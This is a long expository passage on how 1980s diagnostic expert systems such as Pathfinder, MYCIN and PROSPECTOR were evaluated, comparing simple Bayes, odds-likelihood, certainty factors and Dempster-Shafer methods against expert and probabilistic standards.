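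### The naive Dempster-Shafer method

Dempster-Shafer theory lets evidence support a set of hypotheses without dividing the support among its members. For example, a finding might assign a "mass" of 0.6 to the set of all lymphomas, without favoring any one of them, and leave the remaining 0.4 uncommitted.

Pathfinder's method used very little of this. For each disease the team considered only two possibilities, d and not d. A finding assigned some mass to d and left the rest uncommitted, and never assigned any to not d. With these restrictions, the theory's rule for combining evidence only has to multiply the uncommitted parts:

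Belief in d = 1 − (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) × … × (1 − mn)

If two findings each assign a mass of 0.5 to a disease, 0.25 is left uncommitted, so the belief in the disease is 0.75. The principle seems to be that support for a disease accumulates, but Heckerman admitted that the principles behind both this method and odds-likelihood were unclear to him.

The team originally planned to copy INTERNIST-1, an internal medicine program that describes each link between a finding and a disease with two numbers. The "evoking strength" is how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the "frequency" is how often the disease produces the finding. Nathwani estimated both but kept insisting that his frequencies were more reliable. The team eventually discarded his evoking strengths and used P(d | f) as the mass, calculating it from the frequencies by Bayes' theorem.

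In the example, the mass for A is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. The masses for B and C are 0.375 and 0.125.

| Disease | Mass from each finding | Uncommitted after five findings | Belief | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.625⁵ = 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.875⁵ = 0.513 | 0.487 | 0.21 |

The beliefs add up to 2.36. For the formal comparison, Heckerman divided them by their total, partly so that the expert wouldn't immediately see that they weren't probabilities.

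### Why the answers differ

Continuing the example to twenty findings makes the differences plainer.

| Method | A, B, C after five findings | A, B, C after twenty findings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 0.81, 0.19, 0.001 | 0.997, 0.003, under 0.001 |
| Odds-likelihood | 0.63, 0.37, 0.001 | 0.51, 0.49, under 0.001 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.41, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 |

All three methods rank A first after five findings. An evaluator who looked only at the top diagnosis would see no difference between them and might conclude that the workshop claim was right.

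Odds-likelihood flattens the distribution because it evaluates each finding separately. A single finding is more common in B than in the average of A and C, so it multiplies the odds of B by 1.2, and five findings multiply them by 2.49. But all five occur together in 7.8% of patients with B and 16.4% of patients without it, a ratio of 0.47, so together they are evidence against B. As findings accumulate, the method moves the probabilities of both A and B towards 1, and renormalizing leaves each at about a half.

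This error can partly cancel another one. When four of the five findings are really the same evidence, the correct probabilities for A and B are 0.62 and 0.35. Odds-likelihood gives 0.63 and 0.37, which is much closer than simple Bayes gets. Heckerman thought errors had partly cancelled in a similar way in a few of his test cases.

One fault specific to the naive Dempster-Shafer method is that it counts the priors repeatedly, because every P(d | f) already includes the prior probability of the disease. A finding that is equally common in all three diseases should not change the belief in any of them, but this method gives each disease a mass of 1/3, and five such findings raise the belief in each to 0.87.

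The naive method also can't register evidence against a disease. Each finding in the example should make C less likely, yet the belief in C rises every time, reaching 0.93 after twenty findings. A finding that rules out a disease has a mass of zero, which leaves the belief in that disease unchanged. Suppose the pathologist makes a sixth finding that never occurs in A but is as common in B and C as the other findings are. Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood reduce A to zero, while the naive method still gives it 38%. Heckerman suspected that this fault did more damage than counting the priors repeatedly.

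### The link to certainty factors

Both alternatives to simple Bayes are closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors. A certainty factor runs from −1, for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, to 1, for evidence that proves it. When two rules support the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y − xy. This equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is the naive Dempster-Shafer formula with certainty factors in place of masses.

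The link to odds-likelihood is less obvious, but certainty factors can be read as likelihood ratios on a different scale. Heckerman wondered whether this might be so in early 1985, when he was a teaching assistant in one of Shortliffe's courses and heard him explain the model. He showed that it can be in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a 1985 paper that went online in 2013. If a supporting finding with a likelihood ratio of L has a certainty factor of 1 − 1/L, then two findings with ratios of 2 each have a factor of 0.5, and MYCIN's formula combines these into 0.75. Multiplying the ratios gives 4, which converts to the same certainty factor, since 1 − 1/4 is 0.75.

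This reading also fixed a flaw in the original definition, which measured support by how far a finding moved a probability towards 1, and opposition by how far it moved one towards 0. Under that definition, the result depended on the order of the findings. Starting from a probability of 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 gave 0.41, while the opposite order gave 0.76.

Researchers had adopted certainty factors partly to escape the independence assumptions of simple Bayes. Heckerman and colleagues concluded that the model still made those assumptions implicitly, and also assumed independence given the absence of the disease. Their example is a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, suggests appendicitis. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and so does peritonitis. But the pregnancy would explain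 the peritonitis, so appendicitis becomes less likely. The rule misses this because it always adds the same amount of belief in appendicitis.

Certainty factors also help explain the error in the naive method. A certainty factor represents a change in belief, whereas P(d | f) is the resulting level of belief. *The Inconsistent Use of Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985) argues that builders of expert systems had confused the two. For disease C in the example, each finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.286, which corresponds to a certainty factor of −0.71, but the naive method used a mass of +0.125.

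### Why this is no test of Dempster-Shafer theory

The Pathfinder team built the naive method when its members knew little about reasoning under uncertainty, and Heckerman presented it as a warning. Its faults come from the team's choices, since Dempster-Shafer theory can express evidence against a disease by allowing a finding to assign mass to not d, or to any set of diseases.

In this example, the theory can reproduce simple Bayes from the same masses. We can treat A, B and C as three competing answers to one question, instead of asking a separate yes-or-no question about each disease. Each finding assigns 0.5 to A, 0.375 to B and 0.125 to C, and leaves no mass uncommitted. The theory's rule of combination multiplies the five masses for each disease and renormalizes the products. The results are 0.81, 0.19 and 0.001, which match simple Bayes because the priors are equal.

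## Pathfinder in 1988: a descriptive and an informed standard

The workshop claim was about large, real systems, so tests on invented diseases could not settle it. In 1988 Heckerman ran a set of real cases through all three methods and compared the results with Nathwani's answers. Nathwani answered each case twice, before and after seeing the methods' results.

### The cases and the two sheets

The cases came from a library of lymph node samples that community pathologists had sent to Nathwani for his opinion. Heckerman took only cases more than four months old, so Nathwani would be less likely to remember them. He picked 26 at random, except that no two could have the same diagnosis. This spread the test over more of the program's 51 diseases but also brought in many rare ones. Nathwani said afterwards that about 70% of the cases were harder than average and half had many more technical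 flaws than usual, such as tears and poor preservation.

A pathology resident examined each sample under the microscope and entered every notable feature. Nathwani didn't look at the slides, because he would have noticed things that weren't on the resident's list and so had more information than the inference methods did. A resident's skill is also close to that of the program's intended users. The resident never saw Pathfinder's suggestions about what to check next, because the quality of those suggestions could have obscured the differences between the methods.

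Nathwani then received two sheets for each case. The first listed the resident's observations and all the diseases in the program, and he divided probability among the diseases. These probabilities were the descriptive standard. The second sheet repeated the first and added three unlabeled columns with the methods' answers, in a random order for each case. Nathwani rated each column from 0 to 10 and then gave his own probabilities again. He could refer to his first answer while he did this. The second set was the informed standard.

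Heckerman dropped two of the 26 cases. Nathwani had found their lists of observations confusing, and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had given every disease a probability of zero in those cases. This happens when, for each disease, the expert has called at least one of the observed findings impossible. Dropping the cases is understandable, since an expert who is confused by a case can't provide a good standard for it, but it also left those two methods' worst failures out of the comparison. The naive Dempster-Shafer method ignores evidence against a disease, so it would probably still have produced a ranking.

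To correct for the excess of rare diseases, Heckerman weighted each of the remaining 24 cases by how common its true diagnosis was. The averages therefore depend mainly on the few cases with common diseases. If one disease were as common as the other 23 combined, its single case would carry half the weight. The average over all 24 cases would then be only about as precise as an average over four equally weighted cases.

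### Why Heckerman didn't correct the expert

The descriptive standard measures how well a method matches the expert's unaided reasoning. But people, including experts, often break rules of reasoning that they would want to follow. Heckerman hoped that seeing three other answers would lead the expert to correct gross errors, such as forgetting about rare diseases. Heckerman didn't expect much more, because a column of probabilities doesn't show an expert where his reasoning went wrong.

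A decision analyst would have refined the standard further. In a full decision analysis, the expert states his assumptions, assigns probabilities, inspects what follows from them and revises whatever looks wrong, usually many times. But working out what follows requires a rule. A Bayesian analyst would use Bayes' theorem, which is also the rule behind simple Bayes. The other two methods follow different rules, so Heckerman concluded that he couldn't refine the standard this way without favoring one of the methods he was comparing.

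In the five-finding example, suppose an expert, unaided, gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. The analyst points out that, by Bayes' theorem, the expert's own priors and likelihoods imply 0.81, 0.19 and 0.001. If the expert stands by those priors and likelihoods, the probability of A has to change from 0.65 to 0.81.

The table shows how far each method is from four possible standards. The distance is the sum of the squared differences for the three diseases, a simple measure chosen for this example. Zero is a perfect score.

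| Standard | A, B, C | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood | Naive Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert | 0.65, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.095 |
| Expert corrected by Bayes' theorem | 0.81, 0.19, 0.001 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.237 |
| Expert corrected by odds-likelihood | 0.63, 0.37, 0.001 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Expert corrected by naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.41, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.237 | 0.090 | 0 |

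Odds-likelihood is much closer to the unaided expert's judgment than simple Bayes is. Simple Bayes has a perfect score when the standard is the expert's judgment as corrected by the Bayesian analysis. An analyst who trusted odds-likelihood would have corrected the same expert to 0.63, 0.37 and 0.001, and would have found odds-likelihood perfect. Each zero in the table was therefore certain before anyone looked at a patient, because the expert's judgment had been corrected to match the method being scored.

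This guarantee holds only if the analyst makes the same simplifying assumptions as the method. If the expert also realized that four of the five findings always appear together, the corrected answer would be 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04, and odds-likelihood would again be closer to it than simple Bayes (0.002 against 0.062). So a thorough probabilistic analysis favors thorough Bayesian reasoning, and it favors simple Bayes only where assuming independence does little harm. That assumption is inaccurate for lymph nodes, so the bias may have been smaller than Heckerman feared.

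The concern about rival principles mostly did not apply to the follow-up study, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), which compared two versions of the program that both used probability theory. One version assumed that features were independent, and the other represented the dependencies between them. Heckerman and Nathwani still took Nathwani's direct judgments as the standard, and conceded that a detailed decision analysis might have moved his probabilities closer to the programs'. Lack of time may have been one reason they relied on direct judgments, since they got through only 53 of the more than 100 cases they had selected.

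### Two ways to score an answer

The ratings on the second sheet were the first of two scoring methods. Heckerman asked Nathwani to rate how accurately each column reflected Nathwani's beliefs, from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (perfect). These expert ratings took less than a minute per case.

The other scoring method measures how much harm a wrong answer would do. It starts by turning each set of probabilities into a single diagnosis. It then uses the standard's probabilities to calculate how much worse off the patient would be, on average, with the method's diagnosis than with the standard's:

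Loss = Σ p(d) × U(d, standard's diagnosis) − Σ p(d) × U(d, method's diagnosis)

Here p(d) is the standard's probability of disease d, and U(d, x) is the utility of having disease d and receiving diagnosis x. Heckerman and Nathwani later called this difference the inferential loss. It can't be negative, because the standard's diagnosis is by definition the best one under the standard's probabilities. The expert therefore gets a perfect score in every case. A program that reasons better than the expert can at most tie, and it loses marks whenever its better reasoning leads to a different treatment.

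Heckerman took the standard's diagnosis to be the one with the highest expected utility, but took each method's diagnosis to be its most likely disease. Suppose the standard gives a 30% chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and a 70% chance of mononucleosis, a viral infection that can resemble it. Missing Hodgkin's disease loses 70 units of utility, and treating a patient with mononucleosis for Hodgkin's disease loses 5. A diagnosis of mononucleosis has an expected loss of 0.3 × 70 = 21 units, and a diagnosis of Hodgkin's disease has an expected loss of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the standard's diagnosis is Hodgkin's disease even though mononucleosis is more likely.

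A method that gave Hodgkin's disease a 40% chance would choose mononucleosis and lose 17.5 units, while one that gave it a 60% chance would lose nothing. The most-likely rule has the advantage of working for numbers that aren't really probabilities. Heckerman tried both rules for simple Bayes, which does produce probabilities.

### Measuring misdiagnosis in micromorts

The utilities had to account for harms of very different severity. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection, takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. A patient with Hodgkin's disease who is misdiagnosed with a viral infection may die. Heckerman put the chance of curing Hodgkin's disease at 90% with immediate treatment, and at less than 20% if treatment is delayed until major symptoms appear.

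Money is a convenient unit for the antibiotics but not for the cancer. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would not agree to be killed for $10 million. Heckerman used a model by Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, in which the payment a person requires to accept a risk is proportional to the risk only when it is small, typically below 1 in 1,000. Above that, the payment rises faster, and beyond some probability no amount is enough. Howard argued in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989) that discussing medical risks with patients requires a scale suited to very small numbers. He used the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A general anesthetic carries a risk of about 10 micromorts, according to Plus Magazine.

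For serious misdiagnoses, Heckerman and colleagues report, the team asked Nathwani to imagine that he had Hodgkin's disease but his doctor had diagnosed mononucleosis. He could take a pill that would kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p, and otherwise cure him. He then named the value of p at which he would be indifferent between taking the pill and staying as he was. An answer of 0.3 would mean the situation was as bad as 300,000 micromorts.

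For minor misdiagnoses, Nathwani said how much he would pay to avoid the consequences. He would pay $100 to avoid the unnecessary antibiotics, which equals 10 micromorts at his rate of $10 per micromort. The rate is uncertain. The team had asked him about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, which are too large for Howard's proportional rule, and his answers fitted a constant rate only to within a factor of two. Heckerman and colleagues later gave his rate as $20, perhaps because they had rebuilt the utility model by then. Changing the rate would have barely affected the large losses, because Nathwani had assessed the serious misdiagnoses directly as chances of death.

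With 51 diseases, there are 2,601 pairs of a true disease and a diagnosis. Nathwani grouped diseases that had the same treatment and outlook, such as the nine types of Hodgkin's disease, which reduced the pairs to 676. He first ranked the diseases by how bad each would be if correctly diagnosed. He changed the ranking considerably when he put dollar figures on them, and about halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" For each remaining pair, he started from the most similar pair he had already assessed and adjusted its figure. The work took about 20 hours, with help from two people trained in decision analysis.

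Nathwani's first answers reflected an expert's concerns more than a patient's. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment because this helps research, and they worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. Heckerman therefore told him to ignore these concerns and imagine that he was the patient, but patients' preferences also differ. Treatment for Hodgkin's disease often causes sterility, for instance, which matters more to some people than to others. Heckerman and colleagues found that replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change which diagnosis Pathfinder recommended, so they didn't let the program recommend diagnoses. The losses in the 1988 test are also specific to one pathologist's preferences.

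### The results

| Source of the diagnosis | Average total harm (micromorts) | Loss against the informed standard | Standard deviation of the loss | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed standard | 205,804 | 0 | – | – |
| Descriptive standard | 205,888 | 84 | 1,273 | – |
| Simple Bayes, highest expected utility | 206,615 | 811 | 4,079 | 8.52 |
| Simple Bayes, most likely disease | 206,635 | 831 | 4,078 | 8.52 |
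| Odds-likelihood | 206,635 | 831 | 4,078 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 216,371 | 10,567 | 19,101 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the harm in the first column comes from the illness itself. Even with the best diagnosis available, these patients were on average as badly off as someone facing a 20% chance of immediate death. Heckerman printed a loss of 10,587 for the naive Dempster-Shafer method, but subtracting his totals gives 10,567. The error doesn't affect any conclusion.

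The naive method was significantly worse than the others (p = 0.004). Heckerman pointed out that its loss is equivalent to an extra risk of death of about 1 in 100. That comparison assumes that the pathologist always follows the program. Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic when they used the same measure.

Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood had exactly the same loss, most likely because they led to the same treatment in every case. Both agreed with the informed standard's diagnosis in 17 of the 24 cases, while the naive method agreed in 12. Simple Bayes also performed about the same whether it chose the most likely disease or the one with the highest expected utility, because in 20 cases 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook.

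The ratings differed between simple Bayes and odds-likelihood, but the evidence (p = 0.07) falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Heckerman used a test that treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different cases. Counting which method Nathwani preferred in each case might have been more convincing. He preferred odds-likelihood in only five cases. If he preferred simple Bayes in the other 19, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, although any ties would weaken this evidence.

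The naive method's rating of 0.03 means that Nathwani found nearly all of its answers unacceptable, yet half of them led to the right diagnosis. The two scores differ because the loss depends only on the disease at the top of the list, while the rating covers the whole column of numbers. The naive method makes its figures for the diseases more equal as findings accumulate, so many of its columns probably gave similar figures to dozens of diseases. Nathwani may once have been satisfied with the method because he looked mainly at the order of the diseases, which would have given him less to object to.

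Heckerman considered the two scores complementary. Ratings are quick, and they are sensitive partly because experts feel that any error puts their reputation at stake, whether or not it would harm the patient. But nobody can say what 1.19 points on a ten-point scale are worth. In the follow-up study, Heckerman and colleagues reported scores of 8.94 for the version that represented dependencies and 7.99 for the simpler one. The losses were 16 and 340 micromorts respectively, a difference worth roughly $6,000 per case at $20 per micromort. Heckerman and Nathwani compared this with the 40 extra hours they had spent building the better version, and calculated that the effort would pay for itself after three cases.

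Short accounts of the 1988 test tend to omit the difference between the two scores. According to Stanford University's *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, a three-line summary, naive Bayes (another name for simple Bayes) performed "considerably better" than certainty factors and Dempster-Shafer belief functions. The summary doesn't mention that simple Bayes beat odds-likelihood, the tested method closest to certainty factors, only on the ratings, or that "better" meant closer to one expert's opinion.

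### Was the test neutral?

Heckerman refused to use the rules of probability to correct Nathwani, but those rules still shaped the standard. Nathwani had to answer with probabilities that covered all the diseases and added up to 1. Someone who reasoned by Dempster-Shafer theory might have wanted to assign 0.9 to "A or B" without dividing it between the two, but the sheet had no place for that. Heckerman then derived the standard's diagnosis by maximizing expected utility, the Bayesian rule for making decisions.

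This probably didn't help simple Bayes much on the losses, because a method could have meaningless numbers and still lose nothing if it ranked the right disease first. Odds-likelihood, whose probabilities add up to 1 only after renormalization, did exactly as well as simple Bayes. The ratings were more open to bias, because Nathwani compared each column with beliefs he had just had to express as probabilities.

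A stronger objection is that nearly everything came from Nathwani, including the programs' prior probabilities and likelihoods, the utilities, the ratings and both standards. Even the weights of the cases came from his priors. If he overestimated how common a disease was, the methods and the standard could all favor it, and the scoring would count this shared error as correct. Heckerman described simple Bayes's loss of 811 micromorts as the maximum room for improvement in the program's knowledge, but that is true only if Nathwani's second answers were right. The cases had established diagnoses, but Heckerman used these diagnoses only to select and weight the cases.

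One person's judgments can be inconsistent, however, and the test caught one of Nathwani's mistakes. He had told the team that clusters of a certain immune cell, the epithelioid histiocyte, never appear in most of the diseases. During the evaluation he saw small numbers of these clusters in some of those diseases, and the program did badly in many cases because of his error. Heckerman and Nathwani report that he paid close attention to the clusters in his daily work over the following year and gave better probabilities for the next version. The standard could expose the error because he judged each list of findings afresh, whereas a standard calculated from his stored probabilities would have repeated it.

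In the test's defense, all three methods used the same probabilities from Nathwani, so a mistake in them could hurt any of the methods. The columns were also unlabeled, though he may have been able to guess which one was Bayesian. Simple Bayes gave more sharply peaked answers than odds-likelihood in all but one case, and the naive method's flat columns must have been easy to spot. By then he had also praised the Bayesian version of the program. But he preferred odds-likelihood in five cases, and Heckerman found a plausible reason. Simple Bayes seemed to have become overconfident in those cases by counting related findings more than once, which an expert who just rewarded the most confident column would not have noticed.

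The result for the naive method is the most secure, because the method came last by a wide margin on both scores. The scores rely on the same expert, but the losses also depend on utilities he had assessed separately, in a different kind of task. The method's main fault doesn't depend on a Bayesian point of view, since Dempster-Shafer theory, properly used, also rules out a disease when a finding is impossible in it. The naive method's poor result is enough to refute the workshop claim that the inference method makes no significant difference in large systems. In the body of the paper, Heckerman claimed only that the choice of method can matter, and warned against extending the results to other fields.

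The same can't be said of simple Bayes's advantage over odds-likelihood, which appeared only in the ratings and concerned how confident an answer should be. According to Heckerman and Nathwani, experts who look at a lymph node usually reach a diagnosis immediately. Someone who thinks this way may prefer sharply peaked probabilities whether or not the evidence justifies them. To find out whether it does, an evaluator would have to check how often the diseases to which simple Bayes assigned a 90% probability were actually present, which Nathwani's opinion can't settle.

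Heckerman and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that simple Bayes was the most "descriptive" of the three methods, meaning the closest to how people reason. The ratings partly support this, since they measured agreement with Nathwani's beliefs, but he gave them after seeing all three answers. The descriptive standard would have been the better test, but Heckerman published the methods' losses only against the informed standard.

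### What the 84 micromorts can show

If a doctor had acted on Nathwani's first answers instead of his second, the average loss would have been 84 micromorts, about a tenth of the loss for simple Bayes. The difference was not significant. Heckerman concluded that the methods' answers had not significantly changed Nathwani's opinion, but added that this might not be true of other experts or fields.

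The figure measures changes in diagnosis, though, and is a poor measure of changes in opinion. If an expert in the five-finding example moved from 0.65 to 0.81 for disease A, he would have adopted simple Bayes's answer, but A would still be his diagnosis and the loss would normally be zero. Nathwani could have moved a long way towards one of the methods in every case without adding a micromort. Comparing his two sets of probabilities directly would have shown whether he did, but Heckerman reported only the losses.

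The weighting may also have hidden a large loss in a single case. The standard deviation of 1,273 is very large for a mean of 84. One case could produce both figures if it had 0.4% of the total weight and a loss of about 19,000 micromorts, and the other 23 had none. Nathwani would then have changed his mind about one patient with a rare disease, with serious consequences for the treatment. If all 24 cases had counted equally, that change would have raised the average loss to about 800. Other patterns also fit the figures, but this one would be a problem for Heckerman's conclusion, because the informed standard was meant to get the expert to notice rare diseases.

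There is some evidence that Nathwani didn't simply follow the outputs. Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood named the same diagnosis as his second answer in only 17 cases. In the other seven, he still gave a different diagnosis after seeing and rating their answers, so any anchoring in those cases was too weak to make him adopt theirs.

He may have anchored on his own first answer instead, since he had it to refer to. An expert who has just written down 0.65 has a reason to stay near it, if only to appear consistent. He was also an authority on lymph nodes who had supplied the program's knowledge himself, and a less confident pathologist might have deferred to the program more readily. Separating these explanations would take several experts rather than one, with some giving a second answer without seeing any output and others seeing the output before writing down an answer.

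## Probability theory as the standard

Heckerman refused to correct Nathwani by the rules of probability because simple Bayes was one of the methods under test. Several other researchers in the 1980s did calculate the right answers from probability theory, said so openly, and measured how much the results of MYCIN's certainty factors and other methods differed from them. Such a normative standard needs no expert, so a computer can produce thousands of test cases. But someone who rejects probability theory has little reason to accept the scores.

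### Calculating the right answer

Wise and Henrion set out the procedure in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1986, online 2013). They had looked for experimental tests of the common belief that the choice of inference method hardly affects the results, and found none.

Wise and Henrion's procedure starts from a set of if-then rules, each with a probability. The rules alone don't determine every answer. That requires a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of true and false propositions. For m propositions, a joint distribution takes 2^m − 1 numbers. Their example had 11 rules and 18 propositions, so it needed 262,143 numbers.

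They filled the gap with the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that agrees with the rules while adding the least further information. For example, if A has a probability of 0.6 and B of 0.4, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Maximum entropy gives 0.24, the same as if A and B were independent. Fuzzy set theory, a method designed for vague terms such as "tall", takes the smaller of the two numbers, 0.4, which in effect assumes that B never occurs without A.

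The evaluator then adds the facts of a particular case by finding the distribution that fits them and differs least from the one built on the rules. This is called minimizing cross-entropy, and it gives the same result as Bayes' theorem when the facts are certain. Wise and Henrion explain the two stages with a rule that a swollen belly and morning sickness mean a 40% chance of pregnancy, and a male patient who has both symptoms. Forcing the rule and the facts into one distribution would require a 40% chance that he is pregnant, while updating in two stages gives zero.

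To test a rival method, they translated the rules and facts into its own numbers, ran it, and translated its conclusions back. A MYCIN certainty factor of 1 became a probability of 1, a factor of 0 left the prior unchanged, and a factor of −1 became a probability of 0. Values in between were scaled proportionally. With a prior of 0.2, for example, a factor of 0.5 became a probability of 0.6, halfway from 0.2 to 1.

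They also adjusted the errors for difficulty, because a guess can miss a right answer of 0.9 by as much as 0.9, but can miss 0.5 by at most 0.5. On their scale, a perfect answer scores 1, an answer as good as a random guess scores 0, and the worst possible answer scores −1. A random number between 0 and 1 misses 0.9 by 0.41 on average and misses 0.5 by 0.25, so an error of 0.1 scores 0.76 if the right answer is 0.9, but only 0.60 if it is 0.5.

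Wise and Henrion tested this on rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents. In the only test for which they published figures, MYCIN's method was off by 0.24 on average for the intermediate conclusions, while a simplified probability method that assumed independence was off by 0.08. For the final diagnoses, however, the simplified method was off by 0.34, and MYCIN's squared error was only about a third of the simplified method's. So a method based on probability theory can still do badly against a probabilistic standard. They called these results illustrative because they had run only four tests on one set of rules.

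Dempster-Shafer theory always scored slightly worse than chance, which may be largely due to how the problems were translated into its terms. Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, gave the example of Fred, who says the streets aren't icy. Fred speaks carefully and truthfully 80% of the time, and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. The theory assigns a belief of 0.8 to "not icy" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Wise and Henrion added a chance that Fred is wrong even when he is careful. By their reading of the definition, any such chance, however small, reduces the belief from 0.8 to 0. They considered this a defect of the theory, but wanted future work to include "a fairer test". A supporter could answer that nobody who uses the theory would encode Fred's reliability that way.

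### PROSPECTOR and MYCIN on constructed problems

PROSPECTOR, a program that helped geologists look for ore deposits, usually combined evidence by multiplying odds, much as the odds-likelihood method did in Pathfinder. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (1986) tested it on tiny networks with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They generated the complete joint distribution at random, so they had no missing rules to fill in.

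They kept 139 of the 800 networks they generated and dropped the rest because the evidence affected the conclusion oddly, for instance by supporting it when one piece was true but counting against it when both were. PROSPECTOR's error on such networks often exceeded 0.50. They tested each remaining network with 25 combinations of new evidence, or 3,475 cases in all. The average error was 0.014 where the two pieces of evidence were independent and 0.022 where they weren't. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 with independent evidence and 0.083 without it.

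These errors apply to about a sixth of the networks and, although they look small, they grew as the evidence bore more strongly on the conclusion. PROSPECTOR was most accurate where the evidence made little difference and no program is needed. An average over many random networks does not show this pattern.

Wise (1986), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, ran six methods on 36 small rule sets and scored them on the scale from −1 to 1. MYCIN's average score ranged from 0.998 on its best rule set to 0.517 on its worst. Simple probability with conditional independence never fell below 0.643. Three of the other methods did worse than random guessing on some rule sets.

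The remaining method was a version of MYCIN that Wise had tried to improve. When evidence made a rule's condition less likely, MYCIN left the conclusion at its prior probability instead of lowering it. Wise corrected this, and the worst score fell from 0.517 to 0.011. MYCIN also wrongly used only one of the several findings that a rule required. With mixed evidence, the corrected version therefore overreacted to a single finding, while the original had left the probability unchanged. An evaluator with only the scores would have concluded that the correction was a mistake, but it had removed one of two errors that partly cancelled each other.

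### Tuning the methods

Builders of expert systems adjusted their numbers until the system gave sensible answers, rather than taking them from formal definitions, so a test with fixed translations could be unfair to their methods. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987) therefore tuned each method before judging it. For each of 109 random networks, a search procedure adjusted the method's numbers to bring its 25 answers as close as possible to the probabilistic ones. For comparison, they included a linear equation, which starts from a constant and adds a weighted amount for each piece of evidence, and they expected it to come last.

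| Method | Numbers to set | Average error | Largest error on any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did not do meaningfully better than the linear equation, and they tended to fail on the same networks.

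All three do well only when the effects of the evidence are additive. Suppose a machine malfunctions 10% of the time when its temperature and pressure are both normal, and 20% of the time when only one is high. Each high reading adds 10 percentage points, so a linear equation predicts 30% when both are high. If the true figure is 90%, no choice of weights can fit all four cases. The independence model can fit them because it has a separate number for each combination.

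That advantage makes the independence model's win less impressive. Its four numbers are the same conditional probabilities that the standard uses, and it is exactly right whenever the evidence is certain. The tie between the other three methods is better evidence, because the standard didn't favor a linear equation over MYCIN. If MYCIN's more complicated formula had captured something useful about these networks, it should have been more accurate. *The empirical accuracy of uncertain inference models* summarizes several such studies and advises caution with commercial expert system software, since some of it used these methods.

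### Sixty builders and an imaginary machine

Supporters of the rival methods could still argue that people find these methods more natural and will therefore supply better numbers for them. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, tested this claim with 60 volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. The volunteers trained to diagnose an imaginary machine like the one above from its temperature and pressure, until they were right about 85% of the time. Each then built a small expert system with one of six methods and refined it until satisfied. The researchers ran every system on 30 new cases.

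| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN (MYCIN's method as a general tool) | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy set theory | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 93% | 60% |

When the readings conflicted, the machine was working 80% of the time, so a system that always answered "working" would have beaten all six. The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR builders had learned the machine's behavior as well as everyone else had, but they made their rules too strong, so their systems predicted too many malfunctions.

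Dempster-Shafer theory did far better here than on the reactor rules, where it had scored below chance, but both the version tested and the standard were different. Vaughan and colleagues used a simulated outcome standard, counting an answer as correct if it matched the machine state that the computer had drawn for that case. A method could pass by giving the right diagnosis, even if its numbers weren't probabilities.

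### Apple trees and a stubborn model

The constructed problems did not involve an expert, but Henrion worked with one after an argument at a 1986 workshop with a colleague who thought if-then rules were closer to natural human reasoning than numerical probabilities. Henrion recalls in Lumina's *What to do when your model results are ridiculous* that the colleague proposed they each build a system for the same problem. They chose root disorders in apple trees, and their expert was Daniel Cooley, a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years.

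Both interviewed Cooley about the same causes of damage: cold winters, waterlogged soil, and phytophthora, a fungus-like organism that attacks the roots. The colleague's system had a rule that if phytophthora was present, fungicide treatment was "strongly supported". Henrion built an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that also includes decisions and their costs. Its roughly 30 variables included the price of treatment, the price of a new tree and the income from a healthy one.

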